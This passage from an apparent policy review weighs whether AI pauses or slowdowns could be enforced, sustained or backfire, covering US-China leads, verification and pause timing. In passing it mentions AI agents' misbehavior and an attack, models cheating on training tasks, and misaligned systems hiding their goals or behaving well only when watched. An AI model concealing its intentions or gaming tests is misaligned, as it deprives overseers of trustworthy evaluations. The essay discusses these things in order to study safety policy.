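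Carlsmith invented these numbers to illustrate his reasoning, which applies only if both governments believe something like them. He accepts that a government that dismissed the danger would race anyway. Barnett found the arguments for an AI catastrophe too abstract in 2023, so he expects a country that cheats to mostly gain wealth. Much of the disagreement about whether countries would cheat is therefore about how dangerous they would think the technology was.

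### How far the American lead would stretch

The delay from a halt in the US alone depends on how far ahead US companies are. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that they led Chinese companies by about four to eight months. In November, Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a Freedom Frequency article from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University.

The current US lead understates how long China would need to catch up if US companies stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those that China produces itself and those that it gets from the US. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers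 would have no better models to distill or methods to steal. The AI Futures Project therefore expects China to take about a year to catch up if the US halted. It concludes that domestic restrictions can gain "at most a year or so" unless China slows down too.

*America First*, an essay from August 2026, argues that American restrictions might slow the whole world without a treaty. Its author calls this speculation and points out that Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use. Nobody has a good measure of how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American models.

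A recent change in the rankings is weak evidence that China depends on American models. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese article about why US models have pulled ahead again, reports that no Chinese model is in the top ten of the index published by Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, links the gap partly to American companies' efforts to stop their capabilities from spreading. But Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. Qi thinks the new tests are better at measuring long, difficult work. If so, the gap may have already existed without showing up in the old tests.

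The strongest challenge to the one-year limit is *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research group Forethought. Parrack argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China (Wang's figure is seven), rather than the few months' lead in research. Both countries divide their chips among several companies, so a leading US lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Doubling the number of chips doesn't double the speed of research, and Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times faster when both labs have equally capable models. The US lab could therefore match its rival's speed with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

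A country that slows to its rival's speed keeps its lead, which it would gradually lose by stopping. Suppose American labs are three years of full-speed work away from some dangerous capability. If they slowed to the Chinese labs' speed, the work would take about 5.7 years. That 2.7-year delay is much longer than their lead, and the Chinese labs would be no closer to overtaking them. A ten-year delay would need a much larger difference in speed, or a starting point much further from the capability.

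Parrack describes the analysis as preliminary, and the figures could change quickly if China concentrated its chips in one project. *Why America Wins*, an earlier post by the AI Futures Project, estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, DeepSeek barely 1 percent, and China as a whole about 15 percent. If the Chinese government had put two-thirds of the country's share into a single project, that project would have had at least as much compute as OpenAI. The American advantage has grown since then, but a slowdown based on the gap between individual labs would still have to allow for Chinese labs merging. It would also depend on how well the US kept advanced chips out of China.

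Parrack also argues that the US might lose little or no speed by slowing down, because rushing has caused setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has told more than 100 organizations about misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid such problems. This is a good reason for the US to worry less about falling behind, but it doesn't show that restrictions would delay advanced AI for long. If careful companies make progress as fast as reckless ones, dangerous capabilities will arrive at about the same time.

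The US lead would also be worth little if China could steal the models. Parrack says US labs are not on track to protect their models from a foreign government, and wants them to use a slowdown to improve their security. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation to keep Chinese companies from catching up, although it would benefit commercially from both.

The argument rests partly on how bad it would be for the US to fall behind at all. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, since military and economic power also depend on manufacturing, energy, alliances and much else. If Bauschard is right, the US could keep a restriction in place even after China caught up, though few American politicians would find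 that easy to defend.

Protecting the US lead also makes a treaty harder to reach, since China is unlikely to accept a deal that keeps it behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) therefore wants the US to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

Even people who want to slow AI development do not expect domestic rules to delay it for long. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that their proposed cap on research compute would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

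### Which restraints could work

Carlsmith has doubts about a long pause, even though he supports slowing AI down when safety requires it. He considers both what a single company can do and what governments can do together. A company with a lead can use it to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A company can also drop out of the race, but the others will carry on.

He is more hopeful about domestic regulation. Governments already outlaw some research on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks such laws usually deter most people when governments seriously try to enforce them. Governments also have experience with regulators who approve products they don't make, as aviation officials do with aircraft. He would like AI companies to have to prove their case to a neutral body before taking a dangerous step. Still, he calls himself "fairly pessimistic" even about domestic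 rules.

Carlsmith expects control of compute to work between countries for a limited time. A large coalition could make its members reasonably confident that nobody would build potentially world-ending AI "at least for a few years, and potentially for decently longer", especially if it tightened the limits as methods improved. He doubts it could do so for decades. The US might be able to confirm that China was not building new data centers, but it would struggle to rule out a secret research program running on chips that inspectors had missed. The treaty against biological weapons had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons program in breach of it for many years. Carlsmith also thinks surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret AI research everywhere would be frightening in itself.

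Suspicion could end an agreement before any cheater succeeded. If neither government can check the other's research, each may assume the other is secretly improving its methods and decide to do the same. As time passes, each has more reason to fear what the other has found and to leave first, and governments that foresee this may never sign.

Carlsmith sees another difficulty in letting development resume. Inspectors may need to study how a new system works, including the developer's most valuable secrets, before approving it. An American regulator can promise to keep those secrets from other American companies, but the US government would find it much harder to trust an international body with Chinese staff, and China would have the same worry about Americans. Leaked methods would help secret projects catch up, which would shorten the pause. The countries could share all their methods openly,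 but the leader would then give up part of its advantage. They could instead ban all progress and decide later how to approve new systems, but they would then have no agreed way to restart.

Carlsmith thinks a few years would still be well worth having, because alignment researchers would probably make their easiest gains first. But he published this assessment in March 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei described in September. He also warned that AI could speed up the search for better methods. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every four months instead of every eight, a cheater with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in about 13 months.

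## Why governments might keep a restriction, and why they might drop it

Even if inspectors could enforce a restriction for ten years, governments would have to keep supporting it. They might drop it if it became expensive or a rival pulled ahead. They might also keep it long after its planners meant it to end. In 2023, Matthew Barnett thought this likely enough to warn campaigners against general calls for a pause.

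### Barnett's forecast of an indefinite pause

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 percent. He meant legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a world where governments left developers alone. The restrictions would have no predictable end date, but they would not have to be permanent. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking.

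He gave no calculation for this range, but he described three ways an indefinite pause could come about:

1. Governments write an open-ended ban into law because people come to fear AI in general, as they fear human cloning.
2. Governments impose a temporary pause and then extend it. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, which became part of a full phase-out, was his example.
3. Regulators make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban, although development stays legal. Barnett thought this had roughly happened to new nuclear plants in the United States.

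Barnett gave reasons to doubt the first route. When a reader suggested that a taboo might stop AI, he agreed that one could last for decades but thought this unlikely. Rich companies were already trying to build advanced AI, and the rewards would be larger and come sooner than those from cloning people. The chips also run video games, which nobody wants to ban, and few people find a chatbot disgusting. He also expected dangerous systems to look well behaved at first, so the world might never agree that they were dangerous. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 weakens that last reason, since their misbehavior was obvious.

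The other two routes don't need a taboo. In the second, people who fear for their jobs or like things as they are could keep a pause going after the safety campaigners who started it were satisfied. In the third, a regulator could keep adding requirements without any legislature voting for a ban. Barnett favored licenses for powerful systems and compulsory liability insurance over a pause, but a licensing agency could also keep adding requirements.

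Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. He argued that it would delay cures and prosperity, and that governments could sustain it for more than a few decades only by building a global police state. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI policy, replied that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause rather than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. Even if Stein-Perlman is right, a ban lasting 10 to 20 years would fulfill Barnett's forecast without a police state.

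### A standard that no developer can meet

Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because he saw no way for a developer to prove a new system safe. Many safety researchers worry most about a model that hides its intentions, and such a model would behave well in every test. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that a capable AI agent with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer needed to. To rule this out, researchers would have to infer a model's intentions from its internal workings. Barnett thought this would take an incredible breakthrough, and that without one, developers might be unable to prove safety for decades or even centuries.

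People who take the danger more seriously than Barnett did also expect slow progress. The 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* argues that adequate protection would require huge advances in information security and alignment, and that even decades of work might not be enough. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. An official who shared that estimate would find it very hard to approve the next system.

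A law could require less than proof of safety. MIRI's suggested conditions include a long record of solved problems and agreement among researchers, which are demanding but possible to meet. One reader of Barnett's essay thought a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even if it brought only a 20 percent chance of becoming 80 percent sure that AI was safe. Barnett's argument is much weaker if governments would accept 80 percent confidence. They might not, because an official who approves a disastrous system will get the blame, while few people will notice the benefits lost to another year of waiting.

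Manheim questioned whether permanent rules would be a failure. He wanted strong restrictions on dangerous systems to be permanent, with regulators allowing particular kinds of AI that experts had found safe. He compared this to banning nuclear tests but letting laboratories study nuclear power. Barnett did not object to permanent rules if people knew how to write good ones, but he did object to a moratorium in the usual sense, under which nobody builds the technology until the moratorium ends. The two men could therefore disagree in 2040 about whether the pause had ended, even under the same law.

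### Fear of lifting the limit

Governments could also become afraid to end a long pause, because the stock of unused chips and methods would grow each year. Barnett thought they would foresee a sudden jump in AI capabilities and might extend the pause repeatedly or lift it very slowly.

The 8-month estimate that Carlsmith used implies that, if research continued at full speed, a one-year limit would hold back an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times and a five-year limit a gain of about 180 times, before counting any new chips. A minister who was nervous about lifting the limit after one year would have much more reason to be nervous after five. This assumes that developers could use the stored gains quickly, which is disputed.

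Governments could reduce the danger by raising the limit in small steps, but that would take time. Barnett thought a very slow release would have much the same effect as an indefinite pause. For example, spreading a hundredfold increase in permitted compute over ten years would add years of delay after the pause had officially ended.

Fear of a jump helps preserve a restriction only while governments trust one another to comply. Once they suspect cheating, the same fear gives them a reason to drop it before others do.

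### Whether investors would come back

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives another reason why AI development might not restart. The post, from November 30, claims that only two fundamental forces push AI forward. One is Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. The other is growth in investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and the mood of the markets. Investment has made recent progress look exponential, but a pause would break the momentum and frighten investors. Because restarting would be difficult, wolajacy concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", meaning a long period in which money and interest dry up. After that, only Moore's law would be left.

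Suppose a developer needs 100 times as much compute as it has, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years. The developer would reach that amount in a little under five years if it doubled its spending every year, but would need almost 17 years if its spending never grew.

Better methods shorten the wait considerably, but wolajacy's two forces don't include them. If methods halved the compute needed every eight months, the developer on a fixed budget would reach a hundredfold gain in effective compute in about three and a half years. If a funding collapse slowed research to a quarter of that speed, the same gain would take between eight and nine years. Such a collapse could easily double the length of a pause, but it would not prevent superintelligence permanently, the outcome wolajacy fears most.

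Investors would also have a strong reason to return. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a stop is unlikely to last an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget such a valuable technology. Her argument is a convincing reason to doubt that a stop would be permanent, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would last 20 years, since investors could remember AI and still refuse to fund it while they feared another ban.

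AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an earlier analysis by Stein-Perlman, describes some of the links behind wolajacy's argument. AI products earn money that pays for bigger models, the promise of better models attracts investors, and leading companies find it easier to hire and keep researchers. A halt would weaken all of these links, but less so if companies could still sell their existing models, as MIRI proposes, because they would keep some revenue and staff. Pacing would hurt investment less than a halt, since investors could still expect better products.

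A pause is also unlikely to cause both a deep AI winter and a huge stock of idle chips, because fewer unused chips build up if investors stop paying for data centers. Governments would then have less reason to fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Some danger would remain, because researchers could still have found better methods.

### How a limit could end

Stein-Perlman thought it plausible, but far from inevitable, that a ceiling on training compute would disappear suddenly. His list of ways this could happen is below, with the people who would have to act in each case.

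| How it ends | What leads to it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The end date passes without a renewal | Nobody |
| Condition met | Developers or governments meet the stated test | Whoever judges the test |
| Repeal | The government changes its mind about AI's risks or benefits, or about how well the policy works | The government or legislature |
| Alarm at a rival | Another country makes a startling advance, or seems about to | The government or legislature, probably in a hurry |
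| Court ruling | Judges find the restriction illegal | Somebody who sues, and a court |

Political inertia can help or hurt a restriction, depending on its design. A fixed-length pause ends unless its supporters win a vote to extend it, while a law with no end date stays in force until its opponents win a vote to repeal it. The divisions that have kept Congress from passing a frontier AI law could also make one hard to repeal. An emergency order from a single official would be much easier to undo, because that official's successor could withdraw it.

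If only the US restricts AI, a rival's progress is the most likely reason for it to end the restrictions early. The AI Futures Project expects China to catch up about a year after a US halt. According to AI Impacts, companies might also try to leave the country. If they could not, strict domestic rules could quickly make both American AI developers and the rules largely irrelevant. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

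Some supporters of a pause would decide in advance when to end it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's preferred course, in which the US would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. The US would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing the race.

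Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something similar for a single company. The company would stop training more capable models, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if its competitors did not pause too.

Both plans require someone to judge what a rival intends. Irving argues that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence of intent, so he thinks getting them to promise to pause if others do may be no easier than getting them to pause outright. His own plan has the same weakness, because a company would need ambiguous evidence about its competitors to decide when to resume. It might resume too early because its investors are impatient, or wait too long because resuming would be embarrassing.

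Stein-Perlman advised governments to plan for the end of a ceiling when they create it. He preferred rules that require safety audits of training runs, or perhaps a ceiling that rises gradually, to a ceiling that simply expires. Repeal could also do lasting damage. Carlsmith worries that badly designed restrictions could fail to make anyone safer and cause a backlash that would make it harder for governments to impose better ones.

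### Lost income and pressure from industry

A restriction that works will cost a lot of money, because companies will lose sales of the models they are not allowed to build and governments will lose the tax on those sales. Patients may also wait longer for treatments. Barnett cites work by the economist Chad Jones which implies that people alive today might rationally accept a surprisingly high risk of extinction to get advanced AI sooner. If many voters came to see the choice this way, they could push for repeal even while believing that AI was dangerous.

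People rarely campaign for benefits they have never had. The loudest opponents of a restriction are likely to be those who lose something they already own, such as investors in half-built data centers, and they may warn of a recession. Yglesias (2026) argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. If builders and electricity moved to other industries, the wider economy would suffer less than AI investors, and the case for repeal would be weaker. AI companies would then have to win those resources back after the pause, which fits wolajacy's view that restarting would be hard.

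The industry doesn't all want the same thing either. In September 2026, the journalist Raphael Kahan wrote in a Hebrew commentary for the Israeli news site ynet that the dangers were real, but that AI executives also had selfish reasons to call for slower development and tighter rules. He argued that their companies were burning through cash, their investors were getting impatient, and free open models threatened their business. Strict rules would hinder their competitors.

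A company that gains from a rule will lobby to keep it. An established developer might defend expensive audits that a start-up could not afford, which would make Barnett's third route more likely. But the same company would probably fight a ban on its own next model. Amodei supports pacing and rejects a pause, so pressure from companies like Anthropic might help preserve mild restrictions while weakening the strict ones that could delay AI for a decade.

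### Early pressure and later inertia

The arguments for repeal and for permanence could both be right, because they apply most strongly at different times. Repeal is most likely in the first year or two of a halt, when AI companies would still have their money, researchers and lobbyists, and investors would be facing fresh losses. If only the US had stopped, China would also be catching up.

A restriction that survived those years would have weaker opponents. Researchers would have found other work, investors would have written off their losses, and a regulator would have its own staff and procedures. Officials would also worry more about the progress that had built up. By then the government might keep the restriction mainly because nobody wanted to be responsible for ending it.

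Later still, the restriction could remain law but stop delaying AI. If chips and methods had improved enough, developers could break the law cheaply and in secret. Barnett recognized this possibility when he wrote that some bans on other technologies might last until enforcing them became infeasible.

A treaty that included China would be more likely to last into the middle period than an American law alone, because neither government would see its main rival openly pulling ahead. One commenter on Barnett's essay doubted that a short pause would turn into a long one, because AI know-how would spread to countries with lax rules and other countries would then feel they had to compete. Barnett replied that he had called a long pause only somewhat plausible. The objection is strong if the countries with lax rules can get enough chips, but much weaker if a few governments still control the supply.

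### Later forecasts

Later forecasts mostly concern a planned international deal, while Barnett's covers any legal restriction that lasts long enough. Plan A rates its own deal as unlikely to happen and gives it only about even odds of lasting ten years in good order if it does. Friedman objects, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs. The scenario is therefore poor evidence that governments would keep the deal, and the low estimates in Plan A are more informative.

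Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, links the length of a delay to political will. He envisions about ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government acts to secure a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has to rely on its own lead. These are planning assumptions rather than probabilities, but they imply that half-hearted support would produce a delay of far less than a decade.

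None of these figures directly confirms or refutes Barnett's range. Plan A would not count as an indefinite pause under his definition, because it delays AI that matches top experts by only about five years. MIRI's halt would count if it lasted. Strict rules that the US, China and other countries each adopted for their own reasons would also count, but treaty forecasts don't cover that possibility.

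Still, the upper half of Barnett's range is hard to defend. Restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years only if every country able to build it kept them despite early pressure for repeal and could still enforce them as computing became cheaper. A figure near 10 percent is easier to believe, particularly if more incidents turn the public against AI.

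## The case that a fixed-length pause is worse than none

A pause that ended on schedule could not become the indefinite ban that Barnett feared. But many people who worry about AI think that even this kind of pause could do more harm than good. Their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. The pause ends on its date, whether or not anyone has made AI safer.
2. Safety researchers learn little in the meantime, because they can only study models much weaker than the dangerous ones.
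3. Chips and methods keep improving, so capabilities rise faster after the pause than they would have without it.
4. Sudden progress is more dangerous than gradual progress.
5. Careful developers obey the pause and lose ground to careless ones.
6. The pause uses up political support that would have done more good later.
7. Together, these harms outweigh the value of the extra time.

Claims 1 and 2 show only that a pause would be of little use. If nothing else went wrong, the world would face the same danger a few months later. A pause is worse than none only if it causes some harm. Sudden progress after the restart would be one such harm, but only if claims 3 and 4 are both true. Careful developers could also lose their lead to careless ones, or political support could be wasted, and any one of these three harms could be enough. The conclusion still depends on claim 7, but if researchers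 would learn almost nothing during the pause, even a small harm would make it worse than none.

### Sudden progress after a halt

In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, watch how it fails and fix it. When AI improves gradually, researchers can do this with each new model and use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe came from a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AIs suddenly become much more capable.

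She expected a pause to damage this process of trial and error in two ways. During the pause, researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. As evidence that this would go badly, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and she thought most of the results were useless or misleading.

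After a long pause, developers would have much better hardware, because most proposals did not restrict chip research and computing power per dollar had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Belrose doubted that governments would release this capacity slowly, because countries that had not paused would be catching up and politicians would want to lift the restrictions quickly. In six months, computing power per dollar would improve by only about 15 percent, so her warning about hardware mostly concerns long pauses.

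In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives similar reasons why almost nobody in the debate defended a six-month pause. He expected it to slow the search for better methods very slightly and hardware not at all. When it ended, companies would make six months of progress in one jump, without the chance to find problems in the weaker models in between. The pause would give people more time to work on alignment and prepare politically, but he thought a plain six-month halt would use that time poorly, because it would come before researchers had the most useful models to study and governments would have no plan for it. He still thought carefully designed short pauses could greatly improve the outcome.

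The simplest reply is that governments don't have to remove all the limits at once. One commenter on Belrose's essay agreed that removing them all at once after a temporary pause would make a fast takeoff more likely, but disputed her claim that alignment researchers need larger models. A halt that lasts until experts agree it is safe to continue, like MIRI's, would avoid the jump on a set date that worries Belrose, but it would no longer be a fixed-length pause.

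Belrose's argument also assumes that progress will be gradual without a pause. But AI now helps to build its successors, so progress may be sudden either way, and a jump after a pause would then be a smaller disadvantage.

### What researchers could do with the time

Belrose's complaint about weak models applies much less now than it did in 2023, because researchers can study serious misbehavior directly in the models they have. Mowshowitz quotes several people on what they would do with more time. One of them, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, wants better tools for understanding models' internal workings, more independent auditors, and a large effort to automate alignment research.

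Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation suggests projects that he thinks any good researcher at a top company could do. For example, researchers could remove every opportunity to cheat from old training tasks, then retrain a model on them to see whether it stops cheating. As far as he knew, only about 20 of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were working on critical projects of this kind. A pause could relieve this shortage by freeing capabilities researchers to work on them.

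Irving is also more hopeful about theory than Belrose. In an interview with Reed, he argues that experiments on today's models can only provide evidence from systems weaker than a superintelligence, so his new organization, Resolution, will combine such experiments with theoretical work.

However, a pause does not guarantee that companies will use the time well. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in September that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he said companies still seemed to lack "serious preventative controls" and needed to use the time to introduce them. A law could require this work during a pause, but an end date alone gives companies no reason to do it.

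### Choosing the right months

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He separates the years before developers can build a transformative system from the wait between building it and deploying it widely. He expects moderate safety progress in the earlier period, because researchers can then study only the system's predecessors.

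Once the real system exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects very fast progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. After that the easier problems run out, and progress returns to a moderate pace for several years before becoming very slow. A six-month pause at the start of this period would therefore achieve much more than the same pause several years earlier. In some of his scenarios, developers should speed up at first to reach the productive months sooner.

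These rates are assumptions, and the best length for a pause depends heavily on them. In Bostrom's simplest model, a longer wait lets safety work reduce the risk of catastrophe, but more people die of ordinary causes before AI can help them. The wait that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that everyone dies if developers deploy the system now, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly death rate is m₀ before deployment (1 in 40) and m₁ after a success (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is not to wait. The formula gives these results:

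| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting isn't worth the lives lost by it if safety research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if research moves very fast. A legislator who set an end date in advance would have to guess both the starting risk and the speed of research, and a reasonable mistake about either could make the date wrong by years.

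The model counts only people alive today. Bostrom says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that this is the correct moral view or the one he would endorse overall. Anyone who also cares about future generations should usually accept a longer wait, because extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of existing people.

Felipe Calero reaches a similar conclusion about timing in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026). He calls the range of capabilities just below the dangerous level, where preparation is most effective, the "critical window". Suppose AI will enter this window in 18 months and normally take a year to pass through it. A six-month pause now would delay its entry by six months, but researchers would still have only a year inside the window. If developers were still catching up and moving 50 percent faster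 than usual, researchers would have eight months. A cap that halved the pace throughout the window would give them two years.

In this example, an early pause could be worse than none even if it delayed dangerous AI. The pause does harm only if developers are still catching up when they reach the window. If the window is far enough away, they will have caught up by then, and the pause will have little effect on how long they spend in the window.

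Nobody knows exactly where the window begins, which Calero considers another reason to slow down gradually. He accepts that a full pause could be right if danger appeared suddenly at some level of capability, or if there were no good warning signs. It could also be right if researchers gained little from stronger models, or needed so much time that only a complete stop would provide it. Many supporters of a long halt believe at least one of these things, so their disagreement with Calero is largely about how the danger will arrive.

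Others think waiting for the ideal moment is itself dangerous. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues against waiting until AI can help with safety research. By then, companies would probably have more money and influence, and AI might be improving too fast for a government to react. Pausing somewhat early could therefore be better than waiting for the perfect time and never pausing at all.

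A pause would also be less obviously premature now than in 2023. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies had shared safety standards, rather than for a fixed period.

### Restarting in a worse position

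Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, thinks the world could be worse prepared after a pause than before it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and resume later in a worse position. He explained why in *Press Play To Continue*, written that spring, shortly after Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction.

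Leicht argues that the current situation is better than people could reasonably have expected. Developers have been finding new methods about as soon as hardware could support them, so there is little unused computing power for a sudden jump. Several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He expects that if the US stopped, money, chips and researchers would eventually gather elsewhere. The industry that emerged might be beyond the reach of democratic governments and determined to avoid another pause.

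*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that Leicht treats a pause like a new random draw from a fixed set of possible futures. A pause would leave many things as they were, and governments could use it to improve others. The chip industry couldn't move to another continent in six months. Leicht's warning is more convincing for a pause of several years, especially if investors lose interest or other countries build their own supply chains.

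A known end date also makes it easier to prepare for a restart. Companies could reserve data centers, collect training data and test methods in small experiments, then begin their largest runs on the first legal day. Investors would know when to provide the money. Calero adds that better chips and methods would make those runs more profitable, so companies could spend more on them than before. Governments could limit these preparations by restricting all research compute instead of only large training runs. A known end date also has some benefit, because it would help companies keep their staff and investors during the halt.

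The harm to careful developers depends mostly on who takes part. Alexander feared that a pause in the US would let China catch up, and that the companies most concerned about safety would be the most likely to obey. If China needs about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project expects, a six-month pause might cut American companies' lead roughly in half, leaving them less time to spare when the danger is greater.

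A company that paused alone could lose even more, because its closest rival may be only weeks behind. A 2026 report, summarized by Fudan University in Shanghai, therefore proposes that leading labs in several countries stop together, on stated conditions and with effective verification. If everyone stopped at once, careful developers would not lose ground to the others.

Bostrom gives an example of a fixed-length pause that might work. If American and Chinese projects were about to build dangerous systems at the same time, neither could safely stop alone. But their governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers were idle. A short pause could be easier to negotiate, since neither side would have to trust the other for long.

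Lifland says the AI Futures Project's plan to pause first and negotiate afterward is partly meant to show China's leaders that the US is serious. A fixed end date for the pause would fit this plan badly if China could wait for American companies to restart. But the date might help if both governments treated it as a deadline and expected something worse to follow if the talks failed.

### Spending political support

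Bostrom lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would be useful. If governments ignore the calls for a pause and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one. The campaign could also intensify competition between countries, radicalize some supporters, or unite AI companies against safety researchers. These last four problems could arise even if no pause happens.

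Most of the other items apply to restrictions in general. An exemption for national security could push AI research into the military, and badly written rules could create paperwork without reducing the danger. Only a few items, such as pausing too early and the jump afterward, count specifically against a fixed-length pause. The list is therefore more useful as a guide to what planners should avoid than as evidence that such a pause would be worse than none. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of the problems are.

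One argument against a fixed-length pause is that it could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic. Irving told Reed that he was fairly unconcerned about lost growth because people could spend years learning to make better use of existing models. His reply depends on companies being able to keep selling those models, which most of the proposals would allow.

Leicht believes the US is likely to start with the wrong kind of pause, a domestic moratorium without an international treaty. Opponents of AI include people worried about jobs, the environment, wealthy technology companies and human extinction. They might agree to stop building data centers, but they have much less interest in the details of a treaty. Politicians facing an election could pass the moratorium, claim a victory and leave the treaty for later. Leicht thinks this would be worse than doing nothing, because development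 would continue abroad.

A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* noted that the Sanders bill would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Leicht had considered such a ban, but thought it would not stop existing chips from being concentrated elsewhere or supply chains from moving over time. The bill at least shows that politicians can address foreign competition in a domestic proposal, even if they have not solved the problem.

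*We're Not Ready* describes an even less promising pause, based on executive orders that the next president would probably cancel. Enforcement would be patchy, and the pause would not affect hardware or methods. The essay calls such a pause bad, but with low confidence.

The 2023 letter gives some reason to doubt that supporters get only one chance. Companies ignored it and no catastrophe followed, which is close to what Bostrom fears, yet by 2026 many of their own employees wanted the ability to slow AI down. The letter provides no evidence about how the public would react after a real pause that people considered pointless, because no such pause has happened.

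### Three ways to end a restriction

The fixed end date causes only some of these problems. The table compares a fixed-length pause with one that ends when AI passes a test, and with a compute cap that rises on a schedule.

| Problem | Fixed date | Conditional end | Cap that rises on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden progress afterward | Likely if all limits end together | Possible, and a long wait makes it worse | Less likely, because each increase is small |
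| Wrong timing | Nobody knows the right date | Smaller problem if the test is good | Smaller problem if the slow period is long enough |
| Preparation for the restart | Easy | Harder without a known date | Easy, but each increase offers less to gain |
| Loss of a careful developer's lead | Limited by the length of the pause | Could be total if others continue | More gradual |
| Lack of political support | Supporters must win a vote to extend it | Opponents attack the test | Opponents push for faster increases |
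| Risk of never ending | Low | High if nobody can pass the test | Low if increases are automatic |

A pause with a conditional end fits Bostrom's advice best. He argues that developers should deploy quickly when tests look good and wait when they do not, which a fixed delay does not allow. But the tests in his model can be weak. He assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20 percent chance of causing one passes four times out of five. Several tests would help, unless the system behaved well only when it was being watched.

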